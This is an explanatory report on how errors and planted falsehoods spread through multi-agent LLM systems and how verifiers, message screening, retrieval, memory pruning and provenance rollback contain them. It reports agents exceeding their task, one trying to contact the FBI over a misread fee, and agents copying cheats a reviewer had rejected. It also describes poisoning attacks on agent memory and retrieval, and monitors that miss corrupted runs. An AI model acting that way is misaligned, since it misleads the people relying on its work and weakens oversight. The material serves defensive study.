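*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best-known test of coherence over long runs, puts a single agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy on its own, but the runs last more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or drifted into loops from which they rarely recovered.

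In one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent mistakenly believed that an order had already arrived. It tried to stock the machine, failed, and eventually decided that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily $2 fee, the agent concluded that someone was committing a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The charge was real and was evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it to fit its earlier mistake.

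Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point when the model's context filled up. This agrees with the edited-history experiment, in which the content of the history mattered as well as its length. The finding doesn't prove that self-conditioning caused the breakdowns, because a false belief about a delivery could mislead an agent even if the agent made no further errors of its own.

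Newer models earn far more on this kind of task. Vending-Bench 2, a later version, lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. In results that Google published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with an average of about $574 and Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,478. Google has since released successors to both. A higher balance is good evidence that a model can run the business for longer without ruining it, but it doesn't show whether the model made fewer mistakes, recovered more often or negotiated better prices.

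### Measuring recovery

It is therefore harder to tell whether newer models recover more often than to tell whether they perform better. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested were better at avoiding new mistakes after old ones, but the experiment did not test whether they would find an old mistake, correct it and redo the work that depended on it. Turn accuracy counts a correct addition to a wrong total as correct, and the whole-run measure counts a run as failed after its first error, even if the model later corrects itself.

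The towns provide a different measurement, the time until someone publicly refutes a falsehood. This is insufficient because a falsehood can keep spreading after it is refuted, as the memo did in the DeepSeek case. In the malicious-message test, agents recognised the danger and still used the material. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly found that in failed runs, contrary evidence was often in the record but agents seldom acted on it.

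A correction may also be temporary. Suppose that each day an agent holding a false claim has a 50% chance of dropping it, and an agent that has dropped it has a 10% chance of picking it up again from an old record. Writing δ for the first chance and ε for the second, the long-run probability that an agent holds the claim is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\delta} = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

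If a test ended at each agent's first correction, nearly every agent would appear cured within a week. But if ten such agents relapsed independently, there would be an 84% chance on any later day that at least one held the claim and could pass it to the others. If no agent could encounter the old record again, ε would be zero and the claim would disappear.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tests whether a false memory outlasts the conversation that produced it. The experiment first records what each agent answers before any social influence, so that a later false memory can't simply be a gap in the model's knowledge. Groups of other agents then present a convincing false account. In some groups, undifferentiated agents form a simple consensus, while in others the agents have distinct strategic roles. The experiment tests the target agent immediately, and again after it has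 condensed the conversation into long-term memory and retrieved it. An error that appears only in the first test would have faded by the second.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) adds a stage in which the researchers stop the agents that have been spreading fabricated claims. The remaining agents keep private memories and can search a simulated web and publish pages on it. An agent can publish a claim it heard from a neighbour, and an agent outside that neighbourhood can find the article much later. A claim can therefore survive without its source in private memories or on published pages, as well as through the pressure of a settled majority, which Banerjee and Moghaddas found could keep a belief in place.

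An experiment to tell these routes apart would have to block them one at a time after the source stops repeating the claim. Some groups would lose their private records of the claim, some the web pages, and some the ability to see what their peers believed. Half of each group would also receive a document refuting the claim. The researchers would then record when each agent last relied on the claim, whether any agent returned to it, and whether the group redid the work based on it. Running old and new models through the same test, with and without extended reasoning, would show directly whether recovery is improving.

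Observers could collect some of the same measurements from agents doing open-ended work. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents memory files, their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village's growth from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight. An observer could follow a false claim through the chat and documents from its first appearance to its last use. Comparing early claims with recent ones would need care, because a change in recovery time could come from the larger group or the longer working day as easily as from better models.

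## Whether verifier agents and retrieval stop the spread

An error is hard to remove once it has spread to memories, plans and published pages, so designers often try to catch it before a second agent relies on it. One common way is to add a verifier agent, which checks other agents' claims or work before they are used. But verifiers also make mistakes, and every check takes time and computing power.

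### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose that 10% of a group's claims are false, and that a verifier catches 80% of the false ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 20 false ones and 855 true ones, so the false share of what it passes is

$$\frac{20}{20+855}\approx 2.3\%.$$

The verifier also rejects 45 true claims along with 80 false ones, so more than a third of its rejections are mistakes. If only 1% of the claims were false, it would reject about 50 true claims and 8 false ones, so an agent would usually be right to doubt a rejection.

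An error rate of 2.3% still matters when a conclusion depends on many claims. If a plan depends on 20 claims with independent errors, the verifier raises the chance that all of them are true from 12% to 63%.

A second verifier helps only by catching what the first one misses. In the table, a claim has to pass both. The middle case uses a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured among three strong models.

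| Verifiers | False claims passed | True claims passed | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent mistakes | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two, mistakes correlated at 0.56 | 13 | 836 | 1.5% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

Correlation matters in the contagion model too. In the mesh of four agents with β at 0.37, a verifier with an independent 80% chance of catching the error in each message lowers β to 0.074. That is still about nine times the level at which the error stops growing, which the verifier could reach only by catching the error in nearly 98% of messages. If the verifier instead judges a given claim the same way every time, it completely stops four in five false claims, and the rest spread as they would without a verifier.

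Reading another model's reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, had Phi-3 14B reconsider its answers to multiple-choice questions after reading the reasoning of Gemma 2 9B. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one, raising its accuracy from 60% to 93%. Much of that gain probably came from following a better model, since Gemma scored 88% alone. When Gemma read Phi-3's reasoning on networking questions, its accuracy fell from 91% to 90%. Both models are small and long out of date.

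### Screening every message

Xie and colleagues designed a screening layer that checks each message after an agent writes it and before other agents read it. The layer doesn't change who reads whom. It first splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of earlier claims. The record shows where each claim came from, which claims support or contradict it, and whether the layer has confirmed it. A new claim gets one of three labels:

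- Green means that the claim follows from confirmed claims. The layer passes it on and records it as confirmed.
- Red means that the claim contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer blocks it.
- Yellow means that the confirmed claims neither support nor contradict it.

How the layer treats yellow claims depends on the verification budget. The low-intervention setting passes them on tagged as uncertain. The balanced setting fully checks yellow claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions, and tags the others. The strict setting fully checks all of them. In a full check, the layer retrieves outside evidence and a language model judges the claim against it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence is inconclusive.

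If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The sender gets a limited number of attempts. After that, the layer removes any claims that are still red and passes on, with a warning, any that are still yellow.

In the water-filter example, the first agent's claim that filter B removes 81% of the pollutant would start out yellow. The low-intervention setting would tag it and pass it on. The strict setting would look for evidence, and if it found the trial report, it would probably return the message with the correct figure of 8.1%. But if the checking model also missed the faint decimal point, the layer would record 81% as confirmed. It would then pass claims that followed from 81% and block any message that gave the correct figure.

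Xie and colleagues tested the layer on groups of three or four agents in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They inserted one false message per run, stated plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security matter, and recorded whether the falsehood reached the final product. They also tested three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages against safety criteria and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks which agent hands work to which, but not what the messages contain. The table averages the published results for three kinds of task.

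| Defence | Kept the falsehood out of the final product | Completed safely | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 56,000 |
| Screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 31,000 |
| Screening, low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 22,000 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 18,000 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 13,000 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out most falsehoods but rarely let the agents finish their work safely. Self-reflection worked well against plainly stated falsehoods but usually failed against those that looked official. Most plainly stated falsehoods fail to spread even without it.

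The screening layer added a lot of time and token use. Tasks took an average of 150 seconds with low intervention, 179 with the balanced setting and 215 with the strict one. In a separate test of the layer's components, groups with no defence took 41 seconds and used about 7,400 tokens per task. If the runs are comparable, strict screening took about five times as long as no defence and used nearly eight times as many tokens.

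Xie and colleagues don't report how many true claims the layer blocked. The small gap between the first two columns suggests that blocking seldom stopped a group from finishing, but agents may have lost true claims or spent time rewriting them.

The small model that assigns the labels gave green to 2.3% of the claims that didn't deserve it, compared with 20.5% for gpt-4o-mini. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, in which 2.3% would be one mistake among the 44 claims that didn't deserve green. They also suggest that the small model recognised only four of the eight claims that did. Withholding green is safe, but it leaves more yellow claims for expensive checks.

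Blocking mattered most in the component tests. When the layer detected false claims but didn't block them, it kept the falsehood out of only 3% of final products, barely better than the 2% with no defence. The figure was 14% without the detection step and 40% when the layer checked whole messages instead of single claims. An agent can still use a flagged claim if it can see it, just as Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

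Some results were much worse than the averages. In LangGraph, low-intervention screening kept out only 20% of falsehoods presented as company policy in data-analysis tasks. For falsehoods presented as security warnings in general-knowledge tasks, the strict setting kept out 45%, while low intervention kept out 82.5%. Extra checking can therefore let more falsehoods through, perhaps because a mistaken check turns a tagged claim into a trusted one, although Xie and colleagues haven't established that cause.

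They also refitted their contagion model to runs with the layer. Under strict screening, β fell from 0.42 to 0.04 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. The error's final coverage fell from 80% to 4% in LangGraph and from 76% to 8% in AutoGen. But the fitted recovery rate, δ, also fell to zero, so β times the spectral radius still exceeded δ in both. By the model's criterion, the error was still growing, doubling about every ten rounds in LangGraph and every five in AutoGen. Few agents adopted the error in these runs, so the estimate of δ is weak. Still, the layer's success in short runs doesn't show that it would contain an error for weeks.

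### Judging the agents as well as their claims

The screening layer treats a new claim much the same whether or not the agent making it is reliable. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) proposes a defence that tracks which agents make errors. In the paper's experiments, six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. Some runs included planted false claims or a corrupted verifier.

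In each round, an outside verifier estimates $H_i$, the share of agent $i$'s claims that are false. The agent then gets a trust weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+\lambda H_i},$$

where λ sets how severe the penalty is. If λ were 5, for example, an agent with 20% false claims would have half the weight of an agent with none. The defence switches off any agent whose rate exceeds a limit, normally 20%. At the end, the agents choose an answer by a vote that uses their trust weights.

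The defence also limits influence between rounds. An agent's answer enters another agent's context with probability

$$P = \sigma(\beta_1 c - \beta_2 D + \beta_3 S),$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. Here $c$ is the sender's confidence, $D$ is how much the two agents disagree, and $S$ reflects the sender's position in the network. Using confidence in this way is risky. GPT-5.3 had an average confidence of 90% but was right only 78% of the time, and the rule gives an overconfident agent more influence.

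The full defence reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. Outside verification did the most of any single component.

| Defence | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Isolating agents only | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Trust weights only | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Outside verification only | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| Trust weights and verification | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| Full defence | 7.2% | 86.7% |

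Verification alone achieved about 63% of the total reduction. An existing fact-checking method, KnowHalu, also reached 8.9%, so controlling the agents' influence improved modestly on ordinary fact-checking. These tests don't isolate the effect of the rule that decides which answers enter an agent's context. In the published procedure, the trust weights affect only the final vote, so it is unclear how they could reduce hallucinations in the agents' own answers.

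The whole defence relies on the verifier. When Jamshidi randomly changed 20% of its decisions, the hallucination rate rose to 10.1%. At 30%, the rate was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence, and at 40% it was 14.2%. Compared with human judgements, the verifier wrongly flagged 4.1% of claims and missed 5.7%. But the paper also gives the verifier's recall as 91.4%, which normally implies a miss rate of 8.6%, so at least one figure needs explaining.

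A verifier that every agent depends on has the same weakness as the hub of a star network, and corrupting it also did more damage than corrupting agents. In groups without the defence, the hallucination rate reached 16.4% when the verifier tended to accept false claims, compared with 9.7% when two of the six agents coordinated their false claims.

Larger groups hallucinated more, although the defence cut the rate by about 40% at every size tested. With planted errors, the hallucination rate in undefended groups rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. The defence lowered the rate in groups of twelve to 9.6%, about the same as in undefended groups of three.

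These results need independent confirmation. Jamshidi is the sole author, and several numbers differ between the paper's tables. GPT-5.3's accuracy is 78.1% in one and 71.9% in another, and one table lists Qwen2.5-7B where the others have Qwen3.8-Max. The reported overhead may also be too low. The undefended group used 3,072 tokens per question, exactly six times as many as a single agent, although its six agents were supposed to answer over five rounds. As reported, the full defence used 10% more tokens than the undefended group and took 8.7 seconds instead of 7.6.

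### What retrieval can and can't fix

A verifier needs something to compare a claim with, and retrieval can supply it. Retrieval grounding makes an agent fetch documents and base its claims on them. Typically, a program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives their text to the model. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) says that the model then fabricates less and that readers can check its answer against the source.

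Grounding can also restore evidence lost between agents. If the third agent in the water-filter example had fetched the trial report instead of relying on the shared folder, it might have noticed the correct figure.

But a document can closely match a query and still be wrong. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that ordinary retrieval systems search a collection whose sources are known and which few people can change. An agent that searches the open web loses that protection. Agents may also search documents that other agents wrote. According to *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026), the document collection in classic retrieval is "an input, never an output", whereas agents in some newer systems write and update the pages themselves. A search for the best water filter could then return the second agent's one-line summary ahead of the original report,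 because the summary's wording is closer to the question. The agent that ran the search would cite its source correctly and still repeat the error.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how single research agents handle a false document when the truth is also available. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent had to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier, but neither named it as the answer. The researchers then added one short trade review that confidently named a different supplier.

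| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The true records were still in the collection. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and find fewer of the relevant records. Some found records that clearly contradicted the false answer but still gave that answer. Prompts that told agents to verify their answers helped only partly. GPT-5.4 did better in another agent framework, MiroFlow, but its accuracy still fell by 48 points.

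A simple model shows how an otherwise capable agent can fail this way. Suppose that refuting a false answer takes $m$ steps, and the agent has a probability $s$ of stopping before each one. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of three steps has a 49% chance of stopping before it completes all three. A larger search budget won't help an agent that has already stopped.

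The benchmark is deliberately severe, because the false document gives the answer directly while an agent has to piece together the true answer from several records. Errors on the web don't always have that advantage, so these results don't show how often ordinary research goes wrong. But agents' reports often have the same form as the false documents, with a short conclusion that is easier to use than the evidence behind it.

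Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) report the closest measurement for a group of agents in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave 32 tasks with attached files to a small team of agents with separate roles, including extraction, analysis and validation. The agents ran GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-235B. The researchers ran each task with clean material and again after corrupting the information extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or adding errors to scanned text. This simulates a polluted source, but the researchers did not plant a persuasive false answer.

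Across 614 pairs of runs, 40.3% of the corrupted runs took a noticeably different course but still reached the right answer, typically using 1.5 times as many tokens. Another 15.3% followed almost the same course as the clean run and used almost the normal number of tokens, but gave a wrong answer. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour or high token use would therefore flag many runs that recovered and miss the wrong answers from runs that looked normal.

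Mazhar and colleagues found that common safeguards often failed to catch the corruption, because the altered information still looked valid. More specific checks can catch some of it with little extra work. In one of their examples, a program misreads the headings of a revenue table, and an agent calculates growth larger than the company's total revenue. The agents try other interpretations and take nine steps instead of three. A simple rule about headings or plausible values would have rejected the table immediately. The same rule wouldn't catch a wrong but plausible figure, such as 81% for a water filter.

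### When checking is cheap

Programs can check some kinds of work much faster than an agent can produce it. A proof checker can verify every line of a formal proof without having to search for the proof, and automated tests can run new code in seconds. These programs are also less likely to make the same mistakes as an agent, because they don't judge how convincing an argument sounds. But they check only what someone has specified. A valid proof may prove the wrong theorem, and code can pass every test but fail on cases the tests leave out. Graders can also have flaws, which is how the worthless proofs in the DeepMind experiment passed.

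Rejecting a claim can be much easier than confirming it. In the supplier task, one late delivery rules out the false answer. To confirm the right answer, the agent needs the certificate and all three delivery records, and must also rule out the other suppliers. A verifier can save effort by looking for a decisive reason to reject a claim, but failing to find one doesn't show that the claim is true.

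For many research claims, checking is about as hard as the original task. A verifier may have to repeat a trial to check whether it measured a filter correctly, and has to search the literature again to check that no earlier study tested the same filter. Citations are easier to check, but confirming that the cited report contains a figure doesn't show that the figure is right.

The amount of checking a group can afford depends on this difference. If checking a result takes $h$ times as long as producing it, a group of $N$ agents can keep about

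$$\frac{N}{1+h}$$

of them producing new work while the others check everything. With 1,000 agents, about 990 can work on new results if a check takes a hundredth of the original effort, but only 500 can if it takes the same effort. If every result needs two full checks, the number falls to 333, and the second check is worth having only if it uses different evidence or makes different mistakes.

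## Whether pruning and tracing memory removes errors

Checking claims before agents read them keeps new errors out, but it doesn't remove false records that agents stored earlier. Suppose a shared store holds 1,000 records, 50 of them false, and a perfect verifier then admits 1,000 more, all true. The 50 false records remain, and adding true ones doesn't stop agents from retrieving them. If one is about water filters, a question about water filters will still bring it up.

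Memory pruning means deleting stored records judged wrong, stale or harmful so that agents stop reusing them. This is difficult because such records are hard to identify, and agents may have already based other work on them by the time they are deleted.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested pruning on three agents that each worked alone, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated model. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one predicted a car's path (2,000 tasks) and one identified network attacks (1,200 tasks). Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used their solutions as examples.

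The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 behaved the same way. This helps if the old solution was right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If it then stores the result, it has two bad examples to retrieve next time.

To measure the effect of errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored solutions with correct ones. The gap between the original and corrected runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model chose what to store, but it closed when the agent stored only solutions that passed a check against the answer key. The table gives success rates for each way of managing memory.

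| What the agent stored or deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Stored everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Stored what a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Same, then deleted records the model linked to poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Stored what the answer key approved | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
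| Same, then deleted records the key linked to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for the first two agents. For the third, the two approaches differed by three cases in 1,200. Choosing what to store mattered more than deleting afterwards, and the effect of deletion depended on the judge: it added between one and four points with the answer key, but lowered the third agent's score by almost eight with a model. The answer key stands in for a careful human reviewer, which few deployments can afford for every task.

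### Choosing what to delete

The simplest rule deletes old records. Xiong and colleagues didn't test that rule, but they tested one that deletes records the agent has seldom retrieved lately. With the answer key controlling additions, it cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. That saves a lot of space, but deleting records by age or use does little to remove errors, because neither depends on whether a record is true. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a stored claim that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source says 2012. The false date is as recent, relevant and novel as the right one would be. An age rule could even delete the water-filter trial report and keep the agent's misreading of it, which was logged later.

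A rule based on usefulness, like the one in the table, deletes a record once the tasks that relied on it have gone badly often enough. This rule does respond to errors, but it can also delete a correct record that agents happened to retrieve for hard tasks, or one that will become useful only when the work changes. It also keeps any false record if the tasks that relied on it appear to succeed. A judge without the trial report, for example, may well give a high score to a tidy plan based on the 81% figure, which would help protect the record containing that figure from deletion.

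Xiong and colleagues also combined the rules on use and usefulness. Their formula deletes only records that fail both tests, but the combined rule usually left a smaller store than either rule alone. In the experiment, they therefore probably deleted records that failed either test.

A third kind of rule deletes records that contradict others. It works poorly when most records are false. Suppose a program compares each record with five randomly chosen others on the same subject and deletes it if most of them disagree. When 20% of the records are false, the rule deletes about 94% of the false ones and 6% of the true ones. When 60% are false, it deletes about 32% of the false ones and 68% of the true ones.

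Comparing records with a trusted set avoids this majority problem if that set is reliable. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that falsehoods could still enter a shared store whether claims were judged by agreement, consistency or the authority of their source. Whether the store admitted a claim depended more on the form of a second source than on the claim's truth.

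*MemAudit* (2026) instead tries to trace bad answers back to the records that caused them. Before the audit, an attacker's planted records succeeded in 70% of question-answering cases with GPT-4o, and afterwards they succeeded in none. Deleting records at random, by how often they were retrieved, or by whether they contradicted neighbouring records helped only partly. The method did much worse when a separate team adapted it to 150 cases that included other kinds of fault, such as outdated records and distorted summaries. It removed only 31% of the faulty records.

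### Tracing what a false record supports

Even a perfect deletion rule may remove a record too late, because other records may already depend on it. Provenance records where a claim came from and which later claims depend on it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that groups of agents log which agent introduced an unsupported claim, which agent failed to verify it and which message passed it on.

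Suppose that the log entry "filter B: 81%" has fed three summaries and two plans.

| Item | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Summary 1: ranking of the filters | The false record |
| Summary 2: cost of clean water | The false record and a price list |
| Summary 3: note for the town council | Summary 1 |
| Plan 1: buy filter B, cancel the trials | Summary 1 |
| Plan 2: replace the old pump | Summary 2 and an engineer's inspection |

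Deleting the log entry leaves all five in place. It may make them harder to question, because an agent that doubts the ranking can no longer find the figure behind it. Agents that have already read the entry still have it in their context. As *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out, restoring a database to an earlier state doesn't remove reasoning from a model's context.

Rollback by dependency starts at the false record and follows every recorded link forward, which here reaches all five items. The system withdraws them and then looks for support that doesn't depend on the false record. It can rewrite the summaries from the trial report. It may also restore the pump plan, because of the engineer's inspection, but the plan to buy filter B has no other support and stays withdrawn. Rollback can't undo actions taken outside the store, such as cancelling the trials.

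Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, found that after a source had changed or disappeared, six existing memory systems still offered agents between 70% and 94% of the affected items. Withdrawing everything downstream of the source reduced this to zero, which follows from the method's design as long as the links between items are complete. Rebuilding the derived items was harder, and their system restored between 22% and 45% of them on one collection of tool-using tasks and between 5% and 33% on another.

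The method is very sensitive to missing links. With 1% of links gone, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% gone, 61.8% did. The published figures lie close to

$$1-(1-p)^{19},$$

where $p$ is the share of missing links. That is what one would expect if each item depended on an unbroken chain of about 19 links.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested whether rollback also repairs an agent's answers. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support for a single agent running GPT-4o, and identified the faulty records for every method. The third column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of all cases in which the agent answered correctly both after the repair and when it repeated the last request with the repaired store.

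| Repair | Correct at once | Correct again later | Sound records kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved records | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4 |
| Clear the whole store | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 10 |
| Trace links, redo selected steps | 85% | 63% | 100% | 6 |
| Trace links, redo nearly all steps | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24 |

Tracing gave the best immediate answers with few calls, but repairs from the selective version didn't last as well as those from letting a model decide. The selective version's repairs failed most often for outdated records, where 78% of the corrected failures came back. Redoing nearly all the steps fixed much of this problem but took four times the resources.

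The experiment provides little evidence about withdrawing derived memories, the step that the water-filter example depends on. The method classified 141 of 143 candidates as having other support, and it withdrew none. Its test for support is lenient because one untainted source is enough, even if that source covers only part of the content. The test would let the pump plan survive with a pump size calculated from the 81% figure.

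Research on recovery is very new. The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Repair in a store that several agents share

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough 2026 test of repair in a shared memory store. Its program, also called MemTX, sits between the agents and their common memory. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't rely on it until it passes checks on its evidence, dates, conflicts with other records and the state of the records it came from. If someone later retracts a record, MemTX follows the links from it to everything that depends on it. It then revokes dependent beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and reverses actions or logs those it can't reverse.

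The main test had 90 constructed cases. Sixty contained a trap, such as a corrupted tool result, and 30 checked that the system still allowed legitimate work. With Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, MemTX beat the best of eight alternatives by 11 to 13 points. With GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6% of cases and that alternative completed 77.8%, effectively a tie. The safeguards were still useful with this stronger model. In 24 follow-up episodes about refunds, GPT-5.5 made no harmful refunds with MemTX, but made them in a quarter of the episodes with the tied alternative. Removing MemTX's forward repair lowered its score on the main test by about 11 points.

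MemTX was tested on cases that its own designers built around the failures it is meant to prevent, so its lead was to be expected and the negative results are more informative. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed every one of these cases with every model. GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring its source, which left no link to follow. These cases concerned privacy, but rollback would miss a summary for the same reason if an agent copied "81%" into it without naming the log.

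Undeclared copying is probably common, since agents constantly paraphrase what they read. If so, the 17.7% exposure from losing one link in a hundred suggests that rollback will miss many errors unless the surrounding program records the links itself.

### Auditing each change of belief

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer*, Li and colleagues, a separate team at the University of Liverpool, propose keeping such a record for everything an agent system relies on. They store each belief with its strength, uncertainty, evidence, source reliability and vulnerability to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the stored beliefs. The system then traces the evidence to its origin and decides whether to accept the change, reduce it, hold it for checking or reject it.

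Several sources with the same origin count as one. The log, the ranking and the purchase plan would therefore give the 81% figure no more support than the log alone. The system also limits how far one update can move a belief. The largest permitted change is

$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the evidence, $u$ the existing uncertainty, $r$ the degree to which the message relies on pressure or repetition, and η a constant. With η at 1, a well-supported update ($Q=0.8$, $u=0.2$, $r=0.1$) could change a belief's strength by up to 0.58, and a weak, insistent one ($Q=0.3$, $u=0.5$, $r=0.6$) by only 0.06.

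Researchers have tested the screening of updates in small prototypes. In four-round trials, a single GPT-4o-mini agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates on its own. The full system accepted none and blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved, some of which corrected earlier conclusions. Without the checks on shared origins and accumulated changes, the system again accepted 74 unsafe updates. In another test, both the system and a plain list of trusted tools reduced the use of an attacker's tools from 6.5% of 400 cases to zero, so this result is weaker evidence for the system.

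The rest is simulation or proposal. The paper's curves showing how the system contains manipulation come from random processes that the researchers specified. Its proposed mechanism for a whole group, which would discount agreement that is coordinated or poorly evidenced, has not been tested on a population of real agents. No test started with a false belief already in the store to see whether the system would remove it. Li and colleagues list corrupted long-term memory among the things they have yet to test.

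### What pruning can lose

Critics can object that pruning also removes minority views and the memory of past failures. The first worry is well founded for rules that delete contradictions. If four agents have wrongly stored 81% and one has stored the correct 8.1%, such a rule deletes the only correct reading. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) suggests that the loss could be permanent. It studies an agent that repeatedly retrieves a few of its own records, answers a question and stores the answer. The first few steps determined whether the store ended up almost entirely true or almost entirely false, and it reached 99% false without an attacker. Deleting a correct record early could therefore lead to a store that is almost entirely false.

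Different pruning rules can delete records of failure. A warning about a rare mistake may go unread for months, and a rule based on recent use would delete it. Deleting the false 81% also removes any sign that someone once misread the report. The scan is still faint, so the next agent to open it may make the same mistake.

But keeping failures where agents can retrieve them is also risky, because agents imitate what they retrieve. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the best memory stores admitted only successful work. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied cheats even when these were marked as rejected, though explicit warnings deterred many of them.

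This suggests withdrawing a bad record from use without destroying it. MemTX and the method of Wang and colleagues both do this with derived records, keeping them available for audits but not for ordinary retrieval. That preserves a minority view for anyone who investigates later, but it doesn't warn the agents still at work. A short correction attached to the trial report, with the scan's actual reading of 8.1%, might warn them without giving them the error as an example to copy. None of these studies compared agents that had such notes with agents whose memory had simply lost the bad records, so whether remembering failures protects agents is still a guess.

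## The argument that errors limit parallel AI research

Forecasts of how fast automated research could move often start from the number of automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can do AI research themselves, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that AI progress will therefore become much faster. A sceptic could reply that a thousand agents may do far less work than a thousand human researchers, because the agents build on one another's mistakes faster than anyone corrects them.

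### Headcounts and ceilings

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for a large speed-up by comparing three imaginary companies. One has 800 researchers and a week, another has 4,000 and a year, and the last, which represents fully automated research, has 200,000 and 50 years. The 800 would presumably achieve much less than the 4,000, so the 200,000 should achieve much more than the 4,000. Estimates of the gain vary widely. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become two to 20 times faster, while the forecaster Davidson suggests that capabilities could increase a thousand-fold in a single year.

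*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by an economist at Epoch AI, comes closer to the sceptic's position. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing that effort and combining the results.

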